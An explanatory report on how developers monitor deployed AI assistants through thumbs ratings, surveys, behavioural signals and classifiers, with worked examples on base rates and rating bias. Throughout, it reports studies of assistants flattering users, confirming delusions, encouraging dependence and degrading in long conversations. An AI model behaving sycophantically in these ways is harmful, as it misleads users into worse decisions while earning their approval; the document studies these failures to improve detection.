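# Monitoring deployed AI assistants through user feedback and developer ratings over long interactions

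## What is monitored after an assistant is released

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that produces text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. The developer, the company that builds or operates the assistant, tests the model before release and usually keeps monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring after release is called post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as any measurement of a system once at least part of it is in working use. The survey, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

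Developers monitor whether the servers stay up, whether attackers can get in, and whether the system complies with the law. Much of the monitoring that Rao and colleagues catalogue is like this and has little to do with users. The part that concerns users most directly is what they call human factors monitoring, which measures how people and the system interact. They suspect that researchers have neglected it, because it made up a larger share of the discussion at the workshops than of the published papers. The gaps they list include a poor understanding of what users intend and how much effort it takes to collect and read user feedback.

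A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. A session is one continuous conversation. A long interaction is either one very long session or many sessions with the same person, such as a chat every evening for three months.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Most safety evaluations give the model a prepared message and score the reply, according to reviews cited in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This method suits a request for weapon-making instructions, where one reply is either acceptable or not, but it is poorly suited to gradual harm. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a college student who talks to an assistant as a companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard test, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence could still shift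 in a worrying direction over those months.

A model can behave worse late in a conversation than at the start. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's own rules.

How well an assistant responds to signs of risk can also depend on how a user spreads them over a conversation. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday things (a message to a friend, what to cook with pasta and an egg) and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs came in the last message. In the other, the user mentioned one every fifth turn. Mental health support workers had decided beforehand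 how strongly an assistant should respond, and their judgments hardly differed between the two versions. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Three other models had similarly large drops. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell less, from 97% to 87% and from 68% to 59%.

These figures probably exaggerate the failure somewhat, because they are based only on the reply at turn 21. A model that had suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 and then gone back to the pasta would count as having failed. Peart and colleagues also tested bare models, without the extra classifiers, instructions and memory that a finished product has. But the comparison changes only the delivery of the same content, and the gap between 59% and 3% is large enough that a difference would remain even after sizable corrections.

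*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, scored 26 models on whether their replies flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. Violations were more common in conversations of two to five turns than in replies to opening messages, though some of that increase may just reflect the larger number of replies in which a violation could occur. The models compared with one another in much the same way in both settings. A test of single replies may therefore rank models fairly well but understate how often each of them commits violations in use.

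*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm caused by one bad output from harm caused by prolonged exposure, where a reviewer could read every message and find nothing wrong. It also describes an even slower kind, in which months of use change what people expect from others or how they judge their own feelings. Better tests of single replies would not help with the two slower kinds.

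OpenAI has announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Because risk can also be spread across sessions that are each harmless alone, the company built what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes that are kept for a limited time and carry a warning sign from one conversation into the next. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% for cases of harm to others. The company ran these tests itself, on conversations written to imitate dangerous ones, and the percentage gains aren't enough to work out how many conversations still go wrong.

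A test can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but even a perfect simulation involves no real people, so it can't show whether the language changed anyone's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this is a question about people, and answering it requires following them over time.

### Three sources of evidence

The most obvious source of information is explicit feedback, which users give on purpose through a thumbs up, a star rating or a survey answer, for example. A slightly odd example is the break reminder that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025. During long sessions, a box appears asking whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Pressing the second button rates the conversation favourably, but it also seems to be the way to accept the break, so some users may well press it just because they are tired.

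Developers also monitor behavioural signals, which are user actions that they read as signs of satisfaction or trouble, such as rephrasing a question, leaving or coming back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that they found the product useful. It also said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. A fall in use may therefore mean either that the product is working well or that people find it less useful.

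Finally, developers monitor their own ratings of conversations. These developer-side ratings are scores or labels from the developer's classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), from other models used as graders, or from staff and contractors. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that acts on such assessments. An adult user names a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify based on what automated systems and trained reviewers detect, even if the user has not complained, pressed a feedback button, or left.

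Developers also use human judgements of replies in training. People rate or compare replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the assistant so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. The raters see single replies, as Help Net Security noted in *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, so their ratings don't reflect the effects of a months-long relationship. Because flattery reliably earns good feedback, this method can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

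### Four kinds of trouble

Monitoring may be looking for quite different things, and a signal that serves for one can be useless for another.

The simplest problem is a poor answer, meaning a reply that is wrong or unhelpful, or that refuses a request without good reason. It happens at one point in one session, and users often notice it, at least when they can check the answer.

Disengagement means using the assistant less or stopping altogether. The developer can easily count it, but it is harder to tell why people disengage. They may do so because the assistant failed them or harmed them, or because they no longer need it.

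Unhealthy reliance is use that displaces something the person needs. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who leans on an empathetic model for mental health support and so puts off seeing a professional. This person looks like a success on a chart of return visits. The reliance takes weeks or months to develop, and a reviewer may not be able to identify it from any single conversation.

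The last kind covers conversations in which the assistant strengthens a false belief or someone is in immediate danger. OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT could subtly reinforce this idea by exploring it with curiosity. Such a user would quite likely give the conversation a thumbs up. These cases are rare, but there may be only hours to intervene.

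### Signals and outcomes

Everything described so far is a signal, which the developer can observe and treat as a hint. An outcome is what happened to the user, measured independently of the signal under test, for example with a validated wellbeing questionnaire. Independence is essential because two of a developer's classifiers can both label a conversation harmful when the user wasn't harmed.

Four invented users show how far signals and outcomes can come apart.

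Ruth runs a small shop and is teaching herself bookkeeping. She asks the assistant for help every week, is pleased with it, and gives it a thumbs up most times. With its help, she keeps books that her accountant finds in order at the end of the year.

Owen is in a dispute with his landlord. The assistant agrees with him that he may stop paying rent until the boiler works, but the law where he lives doesn't allow this. He is delighted with the advice, gives it a thumbs up and comes back often for more. Two months later he receives an eviction notice.

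Nadia wants to get out of a phone contract. The assistant drafts a letter, and the company releases her. She leaves no rating, and because her problem is solved, she never opens the assistant again.

Karl has moved to a new city and talks to the assistant in the evenings. Over five weeks, his ratings of the assistant fall from five stars to two, while his sessions grow from twenty minutes to two hours. He sleeps less and has stopped calling his friends.

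A developer cannot tell Ruth from Owen by looking only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the developer looks only at return visits, Nadia will be counted as a lost customer and Karl as one of the most loyal. Asking Owen more questions would not help much, at least in the first two months, because he believes he is getting good advice. Help Net Security observed that people often cannot report this sort of damage while it is happening.

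Ifländer and colleagues count an effect on someone's emotional life as harm whether or not the person recognises it as harm. If we extend this definition from feelings to beliefs, it seems right for cases like Owen's, where the eviction notice confirms the harm. It is harder to accept when nothing outside the conversation can confirm the harm. A researcher who says that a contented user has become estranged from her own feelings is overruling her, and needs an independent measure to justify doing so. Without one, no evidence could count against the researcher's claim.

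Karl's case is difficult for a different reason: each session may not look alarming on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at all five weeks together. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, argue, without offering data, that many risks of deployed systems become visible only in aggregate and over time. To protect privacy, however, their proposed framework does not track individuals across sessions. It could detect a general drift towards longer evening use, but could not identify Karl. To see his decline, a developer has to keep a linked record of his conversations or ratings, and he may reasonably object to that.

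Outcomes are also hard to track. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the true labels for a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. No one tells OpenAI, for example, when a user receives an eviction notice. Data on thumbs ratings and return visits are plentiful, and workshop participants worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful.

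### Judging a signal

If a developer flags some conversations as dangerous and later learns by an independent method which of them really were, four quantities describe how well the flag worked.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly harmful cases that the signal flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags as well.
- **The base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful, flagged or not.
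- **Predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

People easily confuse a classifier's sensitivity, the share of users in crisis that it flags, with its predictive value, the share of flagged users who are in crisis. A classifier can flag nearly every user in crisis and still have low predictive value. The gap depends heavily on the base rate. When harm is rare, harmless conversations so outnumber harmful ones that even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

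The most serious problems seem to be rare. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also cite a British survey by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 9% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said that one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI counted signs of danger in one week's conversations among all ChatGPT users, while the charity asked a much narrower group how they thought a chatbot had affected them.

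The developer's figure counts explicit indicators, so it may leave out a user who reveals the same trouble in five passing remarks over an afternoon.

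## What thumbs, stars and surveys measure

Thumbs, stars and survey answers all record satisfaction, which is how well a user thinks an exchange met their wishes. A thumb is a yes-or-no verdict, usually on one reply, and the user decides whether to give it. Stars also show how satisfied the user is, but an average of three stars can come from a hundred lukewarm users or from fifty delighted ones and fifty furious ones. With a survey, the developer chooses whom to ask and whether to ask about one reply, the whole conversation or the product in general.

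None of these records whether the user ended up better off. A developer who takes high ratings as evidence that the assistant serves people well therefore needs an argument, and there is a respectable one. People know what they came for. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, and knows better than any reviewer at the company whether it was the formula they needed. To ignore their verdict would be to put the company's idea of their interests in place of their own. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

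1. Users can tell whether an exchange served them.
2. They report it through ratings.
3. The users who rate resemble those who don't.
4. Users would approve later of what they approve now.

If all four are true, the positivity rate (the share of rated interactions that got a thumbs up) is a fair estimate of how often the assistant serves its users. Testing whether approval lasts requires asking the same people again later, but ratings given once are enough to test the other three.

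### Most exchanges get no rating

Reporting is the easiest of these to check because it only requires counting. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives the counts for a coding assistant called Cider Chat.

Over nine weeks, 372 programmers held about 6,300 conversations with the assistant. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of the conversations contained a rating.

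Ratings can be rarer still. In *UXBench* (2026), a study of how people experience AI assistants, a sample of 40,000 sessions contained 65 presses of the dislike button, or 0.16%. Simple rules for spotting complaints in the text found 199 in the same sample. Most users who complained in writing seem not to have pressed the button. *UXBench* attributes this to the button doing almost nothing for the task at hand, which gives users little reason to press it.

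Satisfied users are often quiet too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that written positive feedback, such as a thank-you, makes up only 1.25% of user messages, because people often end the conversation once they have what they want. Nadia, who got out of her phone contract and never came back, is an example.

People will rate if someone asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial of an assistant for analysing genetic data in which participants were instructed to send feedback. They submitted 96 forms for 111 conversations (86.5%), and coverage may have been higher because one form could cover several conversations. The difference between 0.6% and 86.5% suggests that people leave exchanges unrated mostly because they have no motive to rate them, so a developer can't count an unrated exchange as a success or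 a failure.

A large company can collect a large sample even if users rate only a small percentage of turns. If users rate 0.6% of 100 million turns, the developer has 600,000 ratings, which is enough to make random error negligible. But the people who rate may differ from other users, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

### Who rates

The share of ratings that are thumbs up can rise while satisfaction falls. In an invented example, an assistant handles 10,000 exchanges in one month and the same number in a later month, and satisfaction falls from 60% to 50%. Users who rate always press thumbs up if they are satisfied and thumbs down if they are not. Satisfied users rate 2% of the time in both months, but dissatisfied users go from rating 5% of the time to 2%, perhaps because they have concluded that nobody reads the feedback. The thumbs-up share therefore rises from 37.5% (120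 of 320 ratings) to 50% (100 of 200).

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied exchanges | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs up | 120 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Dissatisfied exchanges | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs down | 200 (5%) | 100 (2%) |
| Positivity rate | 37.5% | 50% |

The assistant's positivity rate rose by 12.5 points even though the assistant got worse. The developer might notice that the number of ratings fell from 320 to 200, which is a useful warning that something has changed, but can't tell from the count what it was. The numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down aren't enough to work out the satisfaction rate and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users each leave ratings. The later month's 100 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down would also fit if satisfaction had risen to 80%, dissatisfied users still rated 5% of the time, and satisfied users' rating rate had fallen to 1.25%.

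The relationship is simple when written in odds, that is, the share who are satisfied divided by the share who aren't:

odds of a thumbs up = odds of satisfaction × (rating rate of satisfied users ÷ rating rate of dissatisfied users)

This gives 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in the first month, a positivity rate of 37.5%, and 1 × 1 = 1 in the later month, a rate of 50%. A change in the positivity rate therefore tracks a change in satisfaction only if the ratio of the two rating rates stays constant, and collecting more thumbs doesn't help establish whether it has.

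Individuals also differ in how readily they give feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports how often about 7,600 people flagged unwanted videos on a recommendation service. About 60% flagged fewer than one per thousand videos they saw, while 3.9% flagged at least one per hundred. Someone in the smaller group therefore gave at least ten times as much feedback per video as someone in the larger one. If feedback from users of AI assistants is similarly uneven, thumbs ratings largely reflect the tastes of a few habitual raters.

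Surveys are better in one respect, because the developer knows whom it asked. It can compare people who answered with those who didn't, for example by country or by how much they use the product, and give more weight to groups that answered less often. This corrects for differences the developer has on record, but not for the most important problem, which is that people may skip the survey because they are unhappy, or may never see it because they have stopped using the assistant.

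### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

Even a representative set of ratings would mislead if users couldn't tell when an exchange had served them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared thumbs ratings with a separate assessment of how each conversation might affect the user. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, Claude's developer, using conversations from Claude's consumer service.

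Sharma and colleagues studied what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have such an effect. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions, each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

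They applied this to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, in its own account of the research, gave these approximate rates:

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
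| Action | The user leaves many decisions, across areas of life, to the assistant | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

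The most common route to reality distortion was sycophantic validation. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and they built on the confirmation. In romantic matters, some users asked for complete messages to send and came back for the next one. The classifier also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message may never return to mention it.

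For the comparison with ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. Of the 563,612 rated interactions in this sample, from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% had a thumbs up. For all three kinds of distortion, that share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion. It was also higher among those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was substantially lower among those with signs of actual value-judgment or action distortion, which often included regret.

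This is what we would expect if Owen's case were typical, since he had no reason to press thumbs down until the eviction notice arrived. People who sent a message and saw it go wrong had information the others lacked.

Some of this contrast, however, comes from how the classifier identifies these cases. It can detect regret only if the user writes something like "it wasn't me" in the same conversation, and a person who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs up. It detects adopted false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which almost by definition come from pleased users. Neither measure of harm is fully independent of the user's mood, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks about what people notice.

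The finding about potential is less affected by this problem but has others. The definitions of value-judgment and action distortion depend heavily on what the user asks for. Someone who repeatedly asks "what should I do?" and gets clear instructions has received what they wanted, and their thumbs up is an honest report of satisfaction. If the instructions were good, they may also be right that the exchange helped them. Sharma and colleagues allow that their result could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others rather than a weakness of short-term ratings.

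The comparison is also hard to interpret because it pools fourteen months in which the positivity rate and the share of flagged conversations both rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early period has 75% positivity and 2% flagged conversations, a later period of equal size has 83% and 6%, and flagged conversations have the same positivity rate as the others within each period. When the periods are pooled, flagged conversations have 81% positivity against 79% overall, even though users didn't prefer them in either period. In the real data, the best month had 83.7% positivity, so pooling alone could raise flagged conversations at most about four points above the baseline. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so the mix of topics is an unlikely explanation.

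Conversation length may also affect ratings, since many of the flagged conversations run to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant tend to leave sooner. In addition, the user rates a single reply, while the classifier assesses the conversation up to that point. A thumbs up may therefore be for a helpful last answer and have nothing to do with a troubling passage forty turns earlier.

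The classifier is imprecise. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If a person rates a conversation mild and the classifier rates it moderate, that counts as agreement, even though the comparison of ratings splits the data between mild and moderate.

How much these problems matter depends on what the developer wants to know. Thumbs alone can't establish that users prefer distortion, because they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. But the developer needs only the association between ratings and flags to decide which conversations its staff should read. If flagged conversations get more thumbs up than average, for whatever reason, a team that reviews thumbs-down conversations will see fewer flagged ones than it would by picking at random.

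The ratings come from people who chose to give them, so the share of positive ratings can differ from the share of satisfied users. By the formula above, if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, 79.8% positive ratings would mean that about 66% of users were satisfied. If they were half as likely, it would mean about 89%.

### Why the warning signs and the ratings rose together

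The positivity rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose, sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Among the conditions that Sharma and colleagues tracked alongside distortion, signs of user vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major life upheaval, rose most. A developer looking only at the positivity rate would conclude that the product was improving, and it may well have been, but would miss these other increases.

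The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to these models, partly because it happened over several months, and a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics explains some of the rise, since personal subjects made up a growing share of the ratings, but not all of it, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

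They also suggest that better models may have changed what people complain about. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users would send fewer thumbs down about broken code, and conversations about personal trouble would make up a larger share of the remaining thumbs down. Both lines on the chart would then rise even if Claude distorted people's beliefs no more often than before.

Judging roughly from the monthly figures, disappearing complaints probably don't account for the sharp increase. If the number of thumbs up stayed constant and the whole improvement in positivity came from ordinary complaints disappearing, the total number of ratings would shrink by about a tenth, raising a flagged share of 3% only to 3.3%. Positivity also rose by less than a point between May and June 2025, from 81.5% to 82.3%. The effect could be larger if people also stopped praising routine successes, which would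 leave the positivity rate much the same while increasing the share of personal conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also report that, in mental health and psychology, months in which the topic was more popular had higher rates of distortion potential, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The positive correlation is consistent with users being drawn to conversations with distortion potential, but two things that both rise over a year will correlate strongly whether or not one influences the other. The study also analysed each conversation separately, so it can't show whether particular people returned for more such conversations.

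### Experiments with agreeable replies

The Claude data don't include ratings of the replies users didn't get, but an experiment can supply them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as a person in a quarrel taken from an internet forum, without knowing that the forum's members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with an assistant that researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

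Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant more and said they were more likely to return to it. They became more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. They also became less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of those the assistant had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

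This is direct evidence against the premise that users can tell, at least in personal disputes. The imagined quarrels are the stronger test because they came with an outside verdict. In the live conversations, participants brought their own conflicts, and some of those who were told they were right may have been right, in which case their higher ratings would not be mistakes.

Knowing that assistants flatter people doesn't seem to be enough for users to notice when one flatters them by agreeing with what they already believe. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in a report by Stanford University (2026) that users know models behave in flattering ways. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

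In one of the experiments, researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although the texts were the same. Participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that a person wrote it, compared with the 0.90 points that agreement added in the same experiment. A quality rating thus partly depends on whom the user thinks they are talking to. The label did not significantly change how strongly the flattery affected participants' judgment of the quarrel.

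Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from people marking down criticism, which is hard to separate from a liking for flattery. A gap of half a point to a point on a seven-point scale also doesn't translate directly into a difference in thumbs ratings, since many people would give both replies a thumbs up.

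*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance, though nearly half of the participants preferred one of the others.

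People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A survey question about feeling understood would therefore favour flattery more than a question about usefulness. Asking about usefulness wouldn't fully solve this, since participants in Cheng's experiments also rated flattering replies higher for quality.

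People do not like every form of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic a reply seems, separates excitement from obsequiousness, and only excitement was associated with a favourable view of the assistant. Users may therefore give low ratings to an obsequious assistant but not to one that is warm, enthusiastic and wrong.

### How far the preference shows up in larger collections

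These experiments contrast agreement sharply with disagreement. Ordinary datasets of human judgments show a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared AI replies, and took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied by dataset, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Users have good reason to be pleased when they are right and the assistant agrees, so a developer who treated all approval of agreement as a sign of sycophancy would often be wrong.

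Sharma and colleagues looked for the same tendency in a preference model, which developers train to predict human ratings. They had a Claude model invent 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, such as a user asking the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory, and kept the 360 that did this best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger groups, and checked how often its pick supported the distortion. If the preference model favoured such replies, their share of the picks should have risen as the groups grew.

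The preference model showed no substantial preference for or against replies that supported distortion. The thumbs data had suggested a clearer preference for distortion, but Anthropic had trained this model to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless, which is a broader aim than predicting thumbs. The model also offered little protection, because it sometimes chose a distorting reply when a better one was available. The grader that decided which replies supported distortion was noisy, and it sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best", so the test could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

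## What rephrasing, leaving and returning reveal

Everyone who uses an assistant produces behavioural signals, including the great majority who never click thumbs up or thumbs down. The developer can record these signals without asking users anything, but has to guess what they mean. Any of the main signals could mean that the assistant is failing, but could also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What it is | If the assistant is failing | Innocent reading |
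|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user asks for the same thing again in other words | The reply missed the point | The user has worked out more exactly what they want |
| Correction | The user tells the assistant it got something wrong | The reply contained an error | The user left out a detail, or is the one who is mistaken |
| Abandonment | The user stops without an obvious conclusion | The user gave up | The user has what they need, or the doorbell rang |
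| Copying or editing | The user copies the reply, or changes it before using it | The user copies nothing or rewrites nearly everything | Reading the reply was enough, or the user wanted it in their own voice |
| Session length | The time or number of turns in one conversation | The user can't get an answer, or can't stop | The task is large |
| Return rate | The share of users who come back within, say, 30 days | The assistant let down those who stayed away | They needed it only once |

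The length of a session doesn't show why someone is using the assistant. Ruth may spend two hours with it in the week before her accounts are due, and Karl spends two hours with it on an ordinary evening. Copying, which looks like the best evidence of success, shows only that the user has put the reply to use. Owen would happily copy the assistant's argument about rent into an email to his landlord whether or not the argument was sound.

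Rephrasing and correction also depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) ranks the errors of an assistant for Adobe's business data platform by how users experience them. The mildest errors look wrong, and users can work around them by rephrasing. More serious errors also look wrong, but rephrasing doesn't help. The most serious errors are those that look right. An early version of the assistant had an error rate of over 50%, yet in surveys and feedback sessions users did not seem to think it was that high.

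A developer who ranks problems by how much rephrasing they cause would put annoying misunderstandings above convincing falsehoods. Maharaj and colleagues warn that convincing falsehoods can drive people to abandon an assistant. But people may leave weeks after the bad answer, when nothing in the record connects their leaving to it.

### Dissatisfaction in the user's next message

A developer can infer dissatisfaction from text by having a classifier or a language model read what the user writes after a reply and score how likely it is that the reply disappointed them. Testing these scores requires knowing how the users felt. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They counted the message after each marked reply as dissatisfied, whether or not it contained a complaint. Their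 English data had 824 messages from 107 conversations, and 147 of the messages (17.8%) counted as dissatisfied.

Many of the messages that show dissatisfaction are hard to recognise. One user got a draft Instagram profile for a watch shop and replied only "SHORTER". Another asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got them, and wrote "5 more".

Saito and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. The detector ranks messages from most to least suspicious, and the developer decides how far down the list to go. Precision is the share of messages so far that are truly dissatisfied (the predictive value), and recall is the share of all dissatisfied messages found so far (the sensitivity). Going further down the list raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking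 scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8%, the base rate. The best detector scored 33.2%, about 15 points better than random.

Suppose that 178 of 1,000 messages express dissatisfaction, and a detector finds half of them with a precision of one in three. It flags 267 messages, of which 89 express dissatisfaction and 178 are false alarms. Staff who read 267 messages at random would find about 48 that express dissatisfaction. The detector nearly doubles what they find for the same effort, so it is useful for choosing what to read. But it is much too imprecise to justify acting on a single message, for example by recording that a particular user is unhappy.

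In a product where only 5% of messages were dissatisfied, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would make about one flag in nine correct.

It is less clear that the gain comes from the user's behaviour. A small trained model that saw only the assistant's reply scored 32.0%. Some replies make the problem obvious, such as one in which ChatGPT said it didn't know the program the user wanted to remove. This model's scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers split the data, so they don't show which input is better. The test may also have been easier for the trained models than real use would be, because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored about 26% from the user's message and 20% from the reply, so the message does seem to carry some information of its own.

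Comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some methods considerably. A method that flags unusual messages rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it was given both messages, which makes sense for a message like "SHORTER". The advantage did not appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples were tiny (six conversations in Spanish).

The errors match the innocent readings in the table. After an explanation, a programmer abruptly changed the subject by pasting in a line of code, and GPT-5.1 mistook this for dissatisfaction when it was also given the reply. A Japanese user told ChatGPT "No, that's the one currently airing" but hadn't marked the reply as dissatisfying. The detector missed the dissatisfaction of a Polish user who twice sent nearly the same question about allocating parliamentary seats.

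### Weighing several signals together

Since each signal is weak, developers combine them. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system developed at Amazon for AI agents, which are assistants that can also use tools such as databases. A language model reads the conversation, looks for eight kinds of signal, and gives each one it finds a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight and keeps only the highest result:

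score = highest value of (weight × confidence)

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correction, or a tool that fails to run | 1.0 |
| The user repairs a misunderstanding, asks for clarification, or repeats a request | 0.8 |
| Frustration, drift away from the original request, or abandonment | 0.5 |

A conversation goes on to further analysis if it scores at least 0.7 or if a tool has failed. A correction needs a confidence of 0.7 to reach that score, and a repeated request needs 0.875. Abandonment alone can't reach it, because even complete confidence gives a score of only 0.5. Abandonment combined with frustration and drift isn't enough either, because the system uses only the highest score. This keeps one outburst from counting three times just because it fits three headings. But it also means that when a user grows frustrated, changes the subject and then leaves, the conversation scores no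 higher than it would for the strongest of those signals alone.

Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues also list abandonment among their "explicit" signals, which have a weight of 1.0 and always trigger further analysis. A developer who followed that description would flag everyone who leaves abruptly, including people like Nadia whose problem is solved, while the scoring rule would miss every frustrated user whose only sign of trouble is leaving.

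Zhao and colleagues tested their system on 75 synthetic conversations, 60 with dissatisfaction and 15 without, and it classified all of them correctly. So did a language model that they simply asked whether the user was dissatisfied, so the tests don't show which method is better. GPT-5.1 scored lower on real messages, probably because users in synthetic conversations tend to say clearly what went wrong, while real users write messages like "5 more".

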